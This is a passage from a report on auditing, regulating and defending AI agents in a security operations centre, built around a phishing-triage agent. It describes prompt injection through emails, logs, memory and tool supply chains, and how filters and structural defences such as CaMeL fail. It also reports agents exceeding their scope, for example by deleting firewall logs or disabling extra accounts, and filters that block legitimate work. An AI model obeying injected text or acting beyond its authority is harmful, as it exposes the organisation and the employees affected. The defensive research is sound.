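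Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a hash-chained record at every transfer. Each record identifies the input and output, the source of each part, and how much to trust that part. It also lists which user constraints a summary kept or dropped and how many times the agent has used each approval. Without that count, an agent that retries its work after a rollback could use one approval to isolate a laptop twice.

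They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault.

| What the harness recorded | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfers, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

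When the researchers removed the information on where each piece of text came from, the system identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. The large advantage over ordinary logs is partly due to the test's design, since the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records are designed to catch. The results are a good reason to record transfers, but a SOC shouldn't expect a 98% success rate in real incidents. The records take up little space, roughly half a megabyte per thousand transfers, unless the agent works from screenshots.

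### Running the agent from its log

Most harnesses keep an agent's state in one place and write a separate log, so the log may not match the state. Event sourcing avoids this by storing every change in order and calculating the current state from those changes, as a bank can calculate a balance from deposits and withdrawals.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies this to a framework called ActiveGraph, which records goals, rule changes, model answers and tool results as events in one log. Events carry a pointer to the event that triggered them. Parts of the program watch for certain events and respond by adding new ones. A demonstration that researched three companies produced a log of 671 events, including 103 model calls. A reader can trace a claim in the final report back to its source document and the model call that produced it. NOOA also keeps an append-only history, but it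 doesn't record each method call inside the model's code as a separate entry.

An auditor can replay a run from this log. A model might answer the same prompt differently a second time, so ActiveGraph reuses the stored answers and tool results instead of calling the model and tools again. Replaying the phishing case would reconstruct the agent's state at 10:02:40 without isolating the laptop again. A strict mode compares the replay with the original and reports the first difference.

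*L3M* (2026) computes the model's input directly from the log, so an auditor could rebuild the context behind the isolation. *LogAct* (2026) requires a command and the necessary votes to be in the log before the agent executes the command. This reduces unrecorded events, as long as the agent has no other way to run commands.

Nakajima doesn't test whether ActiveGraph improves agents' performance or makes audits more accurate. Replay takes longer as the log grows, and Nakajima leaves open how to order events when several agents write at once. An append-only log reaches only level 1 on the integrity scale, so a SOC would still need to add hashes and signatures.

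### Full records and privacy

A complete record of the phishing case could include the employee's emails, sign-in locations and holiday dates. It might also contain passwords, which would make the log a target for attackers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection laws such as the GDPR, which require organisations to limit the personal data they keep, but don't offer a solution. Organisations can't resolve the conflict by keeping almost nothing, because the EU's AI Act requires automatic event records for high-risk systems.

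Under Proposition 1, the SOC can drop a field without affecting its rule checks if no rule depends on that field. If it drops a field that a rule does depend on, it can no longer tell whether that rule was followed. The approval rule depends on the laptop, the approver and the times, but not on the text of the email. Some text is still worth keeping for a limited period, because investigators ask questions that nobody anticipated.

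Several designs try to keep the evidence while exposing less of it. *PerceptFence* records its decisions but not the text on the user's screen. The log in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* replaces any secrets it detects before calculating the hash, and encrypts the detailed part of each entry. Secrets have to be replaced first because removing a password after hashing would break the hash chain.

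Replacing names with ordinary hashes gives little privacy. In a company with 2,000 employees, anyone with the staff list could hash every name and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store only a hash of each event's content in the chain and encrypt each event with a separate key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. If the employee later has a right to erasure, the SOC can make her data unreadable by destroying key material, and the chain remains valid.

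But the system derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key. Anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch. Deleting a single event's key isn't enough to erase the event, since the SOC could derive that key again. The researchers don't claim that their erasure method satisfies the GDPR.

### Why an explanation doesn't prove the cause

If an auditor asked the agent why it isolated the laptop, the answer would have the same weakness as the reasoning it wrote during the run, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their record, partly because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

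Suppose the agent explains that it isolated FIN-114 because of the foreign login. The record disproves this if it shows that the agent requested the isolation before it searched the login records. If the search came first, the explanation is possible but unproven, because the phishing email was also in the model's context and a sentence in it may have prompted the request.

To test that, an auditor can rerun the agent with and without the suspicious sentence. ActiveGraph lets a user branch a run at any event, so the auditor could restart from just before the agent read the email, using a simulated endpoint system. If the agent isolates the laptop in 18 of 20 reruns with the sentence and 4 of 20 without it, the sentence probably influenced the decision. But the provider may have updated the model since the incident, and the reruns would then test a different model.

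The SOC should store any explanation that an analyst saw, even though it may not reflect what caused the agent's decision. If the agent wrote "foreign login confirmed" and the analyst approved the isolation on that basis, the text helps explain the analyst's decision.

Finding the technical cause doesn't settle who should be held responsible for it. Even if the records show that the harness dropped Monday's instruction from a summary, the SOC, the company that sold the harness and the analyst who approved the isolation could still disagree about whose fault that was.

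## What do standards and laws ask for, and does compliance show control?

If the SOC, the harness vendor and the analyst blame one another for a wrong isolation, standards and laws give part of the answer about what each should have done. Most of the documents on AI agents are voluntary, and several are unfinished. The main binding law, the EU's AI Act, probably doesn't treat the phishing agent as high-risk.

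### Voluntary frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It sets out a process with four functions for managing any AI system. Under "Govern", an organisation writes policies and assigns responsibility. Under "Map", it describes what the system is for and what could go wrong. Under "Measure", it tests and tracks those risks, and under "Manage", it decides what to do about them. For the phishing agent, this might produce a named owner, a list of harms such as locking out payroll staff, test results and a plan for reducing errors. The framework sets no maximum error rate, so a SOC could follow the process faithfully even if its agent missed 40% of attacks.

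OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists risks with suggested safeguards. The risks include attackers hijacking an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and people trusting an agent too much. A SOC can use the list to look for obvious gaps in a design, but the list has no pass mark.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, offers MAESTRO, a method for finding threats, and the AI Controls Matrix, which is closer to an audit checklist. A team using MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model and its data up to the other agents the system interacts with, and looks for threats within and between the layers. AAGATE, the Kubernetes design by Huang and colleagues, uses MAESTRO to find threats. The AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, and a buyer can ask a vendor to show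 how its product meets each one.

### Advice from six security agencies

In May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

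Taken literally, this rules out much of the phishing agent's work, since the agent reads an employee's email and can disable her account. But the agencies also recommend introducing agents in phases, with more autonomy as evaluations support it. A SOC could therefore start by having the agent search logs and leave containment to analysts. The agencies also want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, which is harder in a SOC than elsewhere because delay there reduces security as well as efficiency.

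Many of the recommendations match controls described earlier, such as a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and no write access to logs. The agencies' suggestion that several agents approve moderate-risk actions looks weaker, because the extra approvals add little if the agents miss the same problems.

They also acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. A SOC could therefore follow every recommendation and still be unable to show that its agent is secure.

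### NIST's unfinished work on agents

An executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some recent NIST documents about ordinary AI systems therefore have titles that sound more dramatic than their contents.

In February 2026, NIST launched a programme on agents with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency promises voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, along with work on open protocols and research into agent identity.

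The identity work has moved fastest. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten design principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a tamper-evident record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet these principles, so a SOC should be sceptical of any vendor that claims to meet all ten.

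NIST is developing more detailed requirements. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the page offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) puts the agent volume last in the release order and expects to finalise the series in 2027.

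NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and is the document closest to the SOC's own use of agents. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, one of its three areas covers AI in cyber defence and highlights the need for human oversight. The draft gives each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3, which could help a SOC decide what to do first.

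### Which failures count as incidents?

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", a term they introduced. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they can also apply to those that deploy them.

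The three sources of harm in the phishing case fall on different sides of this definition:

- **The agent exceeds its scope.** Disabling forty accounts when the SOC authorised one is a control incident.
- **An attacker manipulates the agent.** If the phishing email leads the agent to disable an account, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The SOC has an ordinary cybersecurity incident instead.
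- **The agent makes a mistake.** Disabling the employee's account while she is on holiday is probably neither, since nobody attacked the agent and it stayed within its scope.

NIST may yet cover the third case. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering adding a part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions to its incident guidance.

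These categories help little in the first hour. An analyst who sees forty locked accounts can't tell whether the agent overreached or obeyed a hidden instruction, and may learn the cause only by rerunning the case days later. The immediate response should therefore be the same for both.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the practices name four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host and the network) but leave out identity systems. Mitiga may benefit from such criticism, but the point is fair for a SOC whose phishing agent acts mostly through the sign-in system.

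### The phishing case, requirement by requirement

The table applies some of these requirements to the agent that disables the finance employee's account. The last two come from the AI Act and bind the SOC only if its agent is high-risk.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | What the evidence leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework: measure the agent's risks | Results on recorded phishing alerts | How the agent performs when an attacker adapts to it |
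| OWASP: prevent abuse of identity and privileges | A separate identity with access to one account for 30 minutes | That the agent chose the right account |
| MAESTRO: look for threats in every layer | A threat model that covers all seven | That the team thought of the threat that matters |
| AI Controls Matrix: meet the control objectives | A vendor's completed answers with supporting documents | That the controls still work after the next update |
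| Joint guidance: a person approves high-impact actions | A record of the approver, account and time | That the approver examined the case |
| AI Act, Article 12: log events automatically | A log of the agent's actions | That the agent had no unlogged route |
| AI Act, Article 14: a person can oversee and stop the agent | A working stop control and a trained analyst | That the analyst will notice in time |

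Most of the evidence in the middle column shows that a control exists, but it gives much less information about whether the control works when someone is trying to defeat it.

### How much do the frameworks cover?

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, compares 16 frameworks. The team first compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems thousands of pages long, then used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 threats from it. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI carried out the initial review, in which the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories.

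The researchers scored each framework against every threat on a three-point scale, for a total of 3,088 scores, and treated an average of 2 as the minimum to expect. In describing their method, they don't identify who assigned the scores. The weakest category was non-determinism, which averaged 1.231 across all the frameworks. It covers agents that respond differently to the same input, so a successful test gives less assurance about the next run. Data leakage was the next weakest, at 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

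OWASP's agent security project, which publishes the Top 10, scored highest overall, at 65.3%. It also led on the design of agents, while a toolkit from the US defence department's digital and AI office led on development and operation. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. That could be consistent with OWASP's score if the percentage is the share of the maximum points rather than the share of threats covered. On a scale from 1 to 3, 65.3% would then be an average of 1.96, just under the threshold of 2, and a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%.

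The choice of threats also affected the result. The researchers told the model to leave out risks that several NIST documents already covered, which would lower the score of any of those documents in the comparison. Some entries also overlap. Two describe suggestions that run tools without showing the user, so a framework that omits this problem loses points twice.

The list of threats may be more useful to a SOC than the scores. One threat is an approval system that lets an action proceed when nobody responds in time. A SOC with that setting could tell an auditor that a person reviews every disabled account, even though its agent could disable accounts all weekend without any review.

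### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. That list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, suggests that this doesn't cover a phishing agent in a power company's SOC, because the recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity purposes. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding. The exclusion might also no longer apply if the company let the agent shut down equipment to prevent physical damage, since the agent would then serve more than cybersecurity purposes.

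A security agent could also count as high-risk under the list's employment section, which includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An agent that investigates one suspicious login probably falls outside this section, but one that watches all employees and scores how likely each is to steal data is much closer to being covered, particularly if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions. The SOC should therefore classify each agent by its purpose instead of assuming that security tools are exempt.

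For a high-risk system, three articles matter most here:

- **Article 12, record-keeping.** The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 26, deployers.** An organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

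These duties leave many decisions to the designer. Article 12 sets out specific log fields only for certain biometric systems, so a security agent's log could arguably comply without recording which analyst approved an action. It would then be impossible to tell from the log whether the SOC's approval rule was followed. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Bono's trial suggests that awareness alone might not change much.

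The duties also don't apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But data-protection law already applies to the employee's emails and login records, whatever the agent's risk class.

### Does compliance improve control?

In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), all IBM employees, argue that NIST's risk framework is too general for agents because it has no measures for problems such as unsafe chains of tool calls. Without such measures, they argue, oversight may become "checklist-driven rather than evidence-based". They also object that the AI Act classifies risks but enforces nothing while an agent is running, so a system that passed an assessment may later change without anyone checking it again.

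The second objection is partly unfair because no law can block a tool call, and Articles 14 and 26 do require that people monitor the system and be able to stop it. The first objection is stronger because a SOC can complete the NIST process without discovering how often its agent closes alerts about real attacks.

Khan and colleagues propose a register that links each of an agent's abilities to a risk, a rule and a test. For the phishing agent, the register would link the ability to disable accounts to the risk of locking out the wrong person, a limit of one account per ticket, and a test that tries to disable two. The SOC would then track figures such as the share of prompt injections blocked. This is better than a policy document, but the figures still depend on which tests the SOC thought to include. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in this approach.

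Supporters of frameworks can point to benefits that come before any test. Frameworks give lawyers, managers and engineers a common vocabulary and make someone responsible for each risk. A questionnaire can reveal before a purchase that a product doesn't record approvals. The joint guidance also gives a good example of how a mundane requirement prevents harm. An organisation gives an agent that installs updates broad write access to the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them. Least privilege would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs, regardless of who asked.

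But this works only if someone removes the permission. A SOC can write a least-privilege policy while its agent keeps the old credential, and an auditor who reads only the policy won't notice.

The two sides are partly arguing about different requirements. A requirement to "maintain governance policies for agents" almost always produces a document, whereas an auditor can test a requirement that "a person must approve each account the agent disables". The auditor could set up a dummy account and have the agent try to disable it without approval, first through the normal tool and then through every other connection it has. The sign-in system's log would show whether any attempt worked, and a single success would disprove the control. If every attempt failed, the auditor would have decent evidence that the control worked on those routes that day, but the SOC would need to repeat the test whenever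 the model, the harness or the rules changed.

To find out whether frameworks reduce harm overall, researchers would have to compare incidents at organisations that adopt them with incidents at similar organisations that don't. Scores for how many threats a document mentions don't measure that effect.

### Who answers for a wrong action?

Suppose the agent disables the employee's account on payroll day and 2,000 people are paid late. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so responsibility falls on some combination of the company that deployed it, the vendor and the analyst who approved the action. The rules differ between countries, and courts have decided few cases about agents.

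The deploying company is usually the most exposed to liability. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer who had relied on wrong information about fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small claim about wrong information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that blamed its security agent for late wages would probably lose too.

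A negligence claim would depend on whether the company took reasonable care, and voluntary standards can matter to that question. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. Following the profile would help the company's defence, but a court could still find that letting an agent disable payroll accounts on payroll day was careless. A framework may also help the plaintiff, since the company's own risk register would be evidence against it if the register listed this exact failure and nobody acted on it.

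The vendor may share the blame if its product was faulty, for instance because the harness dropped an instruction to leave payroll accounts alone. Between two companies, the contract largely determines who pays, and software contracts often cap the vendor's liability. New EU product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury and damage to private property, so they wouldn't cover the company's cost of a late payroll. The SOC therefore has to negotiate before it buys. The contract should specify who investigates a wrong action, how quickly the vendor must hand over logs, and whether the vendor must give notice before it changes the model.

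The approving analyst is the easiest person to blame, because the record shows who approved the action and when. In many countries, though, employers are liable to outsiders for their staff's carelessness, so the analyst is more likely to face discipline than a lawsuit. Whether discipline is fair depends on the conditions under which the analyst reviewed the request. An analyst who ignored a clear payroll warning has made a serious mistake. If the screen showed only "disable account fin-07", and it was one of 400 requests that day, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the process.

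The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. For the phishing agent, the SOC manager could be accountable for the decision to let it disable accounts, the engineers for the limits in the checking service, and the analyst only for judging the evidence shown. Such a policy gives the manager a reason to fix the approval screen before payroll day, though it can't bind a court or an angry employee. If the SOC built the agent itself, it can't share the blame with a vendor, and for a high-risk system the AI Act would give it the duties of both provider and deployer.

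## Do the controls hold against outside attackers?

In published tests, the best defences cut the success rate of attacks on AI agents to a few percent or zero, though the agents usually completed less work. Fixed tests overstate protection against attackers who adapt, and most of these tests used office or banking agents rather than SOC agents.

A security agent is unusually exposed to manipulation by attackers. An office assistant could ignore email from strangers, but the phishing agent has to read what attackers write, and it can also disable accounts and isolate laptops. Barnes's *OpenSec* simulation therefore penalizes agents for acting on hostile text but not for reading it.

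### What an attacker could gain

In the phishing case, an attacker who influences the agent could have any of three aims:

- **A missed alert.** The agent closes the ticket as harmless, and the attacker stays signed in.
- **A wrongful lockout.** The agent disables the account of someone the attacker wants out of the way. Barnes expects attackers to exploit agents that are too quick to act.
- **Misuse of the agent's access.** The agent searches or sends out records that the attacker couldn't otherwise reach.

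Limits on permissions help with lockouts and misuse, but do little about a missed alert.

### Where an attacker can apply pressure

The most obvious target for an outside attacker is the data the agent reads. The usual control is to treat all of it as untrusted and keep it separate from the agent's instructions, as *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) adds that an agent must be able to tell whether a log is empty because nothing happened or because nothing was recording. This ability would have helped the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, which often closed real attacks after a search returned nothing.

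An agent can also compare sources. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether metrics, traces and logs agree, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. In the phishing case, the sign-in log is the obvious source to check the email against.

An agent's memory can carry a problem from one ticket to later ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved instructions from it and recalled them later on other websites. The control is to label each stored item with its source and how far to trust it. Such labels eliminated the unauthorised actions in the study where merged memories no longer included the limits on how a claim could be used.

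Attackers can also use the SOC's tools and their suppliers. Gaire and colleagues describe suppliers who change a tool after customers have installed it, and impostors whose tools imitate trusted ones. They recommend signed tool definitions, narrow permissions for each tool and a record of where each one came from. A signature shows who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful tool.

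An attacker's text can gain undue authority when one agent passes it to another. Suppose the phishing agent summarises the email for a separate response agent. The response agent treats the summary as a request from a colleague, even if one sentence came from the attacker. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even when every agent has its own strong protection. The paper's control sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the part of the receiving agent that plans its actions never sees the data.

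The governance software can fail too, and mistakes in its rules can help an attacker. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written policies into rules for a gate that checks each tool call. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for a simulated airline and 13% for a simulated retailer. One proposed rule blocked every action until the customer had logged in, including the lookups needed to log in. On three other sets of tasks, attacks succeeded in up to 14.3% of cases when the rules had skipped one of the checks, and in at most 0.7% when they had passed it. A SOC should therefore test its rules before relying on them, and store them where the agent can't change them.

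Rules in the agent's instruction files offer less protection than they seem to. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness, so they were only advice to the model. Their own audit design assumes that the attacker can't modify the harness, and they say it doesn't yet solve the problem of an attacker flooding the harness with events.

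### What the defences achieve, and what they cost

Several research groups have tested defences on AgentDojo or versions of it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) and *CT0* (2026) evaluate filters, which use a model to identify and block whatever looks harmful. Yu and colleagues compare their rule-based gate with Progent, in which a language model writes permission rules for each task. Peters-Gill and colleagues evaluate CaMeL, which commits an agent to a plan before the agent reads untrusted data, and multi-CaMeL, their extension for several agents working together.

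| Defence | Successful attacks, without and with it | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter in *What Can Be Enforced?* | 4.7%, 0.4% | 25.4%, 18.0% (under attack) |
| S1 filter in *CT0* | 25%, 6% | 72%, 41% |
| S2 filter in *CT0* | 25%, 3% | 72%, 69% |
| Progent | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| *NOMOS* gate | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9%, 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on a separate benchmark |
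| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9%, 0.0% | 24.8 points lower, on a separate benchmark |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the rows aren't a ranking. Some samples are also small. The two *CT0* rows are based on 32 legitimate tasks and the *NOMOS* comparison on 16, so the gate's 8.3-point penalty could be due to chance.

Filters that stop attacks can also keep an agent from doing its job. The S1 filter in *CT0* stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks, but it also cut completed work by more than 40%. A simple pattern-matching filter stopped every attack in the same test, but the agent finished only 18 of its 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter. The strict filter in *What Can Be Enforced?* intervened 78% of the time. A lighter version intervened 12% of the time, but its small effect on attacks could be due to chance.

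*TACT-Bench* (2026) covers attackers who talk to the agent and compares two guards that check its actions. Tool-Guard blocked 5–25% of the changes agents attempted during attacks and at most 5.9% of those during ordinary work. Policy-Guard blocked 21–58% during attacks, but also 18–38% during ordinary work. If Policy-Guard performed similarly on the phishing agent, analysts would have to carry out at least a sixth of its legitimate containment actions themselves.

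The success of attacks also depends heavily on the choice of model. Without any defence, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 did. They warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attacks succeeded against every leading model included in a large public competition.

### When filtering removes the evidence

Filters have another drawback in a SOC because the attacker's text is often the evidence. If a filter deletes the link from a phishing email, it may remove the best reason to investigate.

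Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) measured this effect in *StateFence*. They added misleading text to the alerts, logs or tickets for security incidents, then asked four models to rate the incidents' severity. Each model received 64 of these poisoned cases. The ranges in the table run from the best model to the worst.

| Defence | Wrong severity on poisoned cases | Right on the clean version, wrong on the poisoned one |
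|---|---|---|
| None | 27–56% | 19–25% |
| Remove suspicious text | 41–73% | 28–34% |
| Fixed rules on severity | 8–17% | 5–9% |
| Both | 5–13% | 2–6% |

The last column better measures the attacks' effect, because the middle one includes mistakes the models would have made anyway. Removing suspicious text made triage worse on both measures. A broad filter was also harmful when the task was to list suspicious addresses and files, leading to failure in 42–61% of poisoned cases, compared with 2–9% for a filter that preserved those items.

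The fixed rules run outside the model. For example, if the evidence shows misuse of a privileged account, the software sets the severity to "critical" whatever the model wrote. When the researchers linked extraction, triage and response into one workflow, their full design raised the success rate from 57.8% to 89.1%, while the broad filter lowered it to 46.9%.

These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote the rules by hand and acknowledge that they apply only within the scenarios tested. Some rules can also lower a correct rating from "critical" to "high". A SOC would have to write its own rules and test them on incidents that the people who wrote them hadn't seen.

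### Lowering the odds, or ruling out an action

A filter lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but it provides no formal guarantee, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out. Suppose an invented filter on the phishing agent misses 1% of attempts, and an attacker sends 100 emails. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

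or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter could miss only about 0.05% of attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same failed email again probably won't help the attacker, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

A structural design rules out a class of action, whatever the model does. The simplest example is an agent without any credential for disabling accounts. CaMeL does something similar for an agent that needs several tools. In the phishing case, it would work like this:

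1. A planning model reads the analyst's request but not the email. It writes a short program that searches the login records, asks to disable the account if there is a foreign login, and otherwise returns the ticket to the analyst.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts any details the program needs.
3. Separate software runs the program and tracks which values came from untrusted data.

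The email can influence which branch the program takes, but it can't add a step, such as one that sends login records to an outside website. This protection goes further than the hidden variables in FIDES because the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything from outside.

The guarantee depends on the analyst's request being trustworthy, the software tracking untrusted data correctly, and the agent having no other way to act. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss some indirect influences. Their argument also covers only a hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from a single parent, so it wouldn't apply to SOC agents that share a memory or a ticket queue.

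Even when the assumptions hold, an attacker can influence permitted actions. Misleading data could send the phishing program down the wrong branch, so the design does little to prevent a missed alert. The gate built by Yu and colleagues refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gate also refused a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

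A fixed plan also prevents the agent from changing course. Most of the legitimate tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Investigating an alert largely means deciding what to look at next, so the drop in task success in a SOC could exceed the 21.6 points measured on industrial maintenance tasks. But the drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and it may shrink further as models improve.

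One compromise is to let the agent investigate freely with read-only tools and restrict only its containment actions. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested such a design in *PocketAgents*. Their agents could search the logs freely, but could change the network only by submitting a report in a set format that requested an action from a fixed list. The agents blocked the attacker in 13 of 18 simulated attacks. In four of the other five, the software rejected a badly formatted report, and in the fifth, the agent decided not to act. In each of these five, the attacker infected seven computers and took four files.

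A strict format can cause a missed attack, so a SOC should send rejected reports to a person immediately. Better models may reduce the problem, since GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials and GPT-4o mini in only two of six. The fixed list limits what a misled agent can do, but the agent could still block the wrong address. Barbieri and colleagues base their argument for this limit on the design, and their tests did not include prompt injection or tampered logs.

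### What would a convincing test contain?

A convincing test of the phishing agent would put misleading text in emails, logs and stored memories, with separate cases that try to make the agent miss an alert, wrongly lock out a user or misuse its access. Testers would mix these cases with a much larger number of harmless alerts. They would give the agent working containment tools in a copy of the company's network and score what it did to that network instead of what it reported. Skilled testers would also study the defences and try again after each failed attack.

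None of the four tests of SOC agents in the table has all of these parts.

| Test | Text meant to mislead the agent | Harmless alerts | Containment actions | Testers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Yes | No | Yes, simulated | No, though a simulated attacker chooses among set moves |
| Tsegai and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Barbieri and colleagues | No | No | Yes, simulated | No |
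| Dai and Guerra-Manzanares | Yes | Clean versions of the same incidents | Recommendations only | 12 handwritten cases, without repeated attempts |

Scoring can also hide a failure. Barnes's simulation doesn't penalise missed containment, so if misleading text persuaded an agent to do nothing, the agent would lose no points for letting the attacker continue. Barnes left out the penalty to teach agents to choose correct actions first. A test for deployment would need to penalise both incorrect actions and missed containment.

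The test should also change which logs are available, because real SOCs lose records and switch systems. *APTInvestBench* (2026) did this with 11 models investigating long-running intrusions. On average, the agents found enough evidence to support 44.3% of the attacker's recoverable actions, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0%. When the researchers left only the logs from individual computers, the overall score fell by 1.6 points, but the agents no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had documented before, even though the evidence was still there. A SOC that looked only at the average would have missed these losses.

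The testers also need to know what really happened and keep it from the agent. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) defines this ground truth as the facts established by analysis after an incident and withholds it from the agents during the exercise.

Most current tests also treat each case separately. Shah and Kathrotia note that no single benchmark yet covers a chain of injected text, lost instructions, distorted memories and incomplete recovery. To test the phishing agent this way, an evaluator might plant a false claim in Monday's ticket and check whether it affects a decision on Thursday.

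Adaptive testing is expensive because it requires skilled people. Even so, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for rigorous red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority for AI security. In red-teaming, testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Some members of Gekker's team sell such testing.

The number of attempts also matters. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw no successes in 949 attacks on each model protected by multi-CaMeL, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a success to show that a filter misses fewer than 0.05% of them. For a structural design, they would learn more from checking its assumptions than from repeating attacks, for example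 by looking for a route to the endpoint system that the design doesn't cover.

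## What happened when agents exceeded their authority in 2026?

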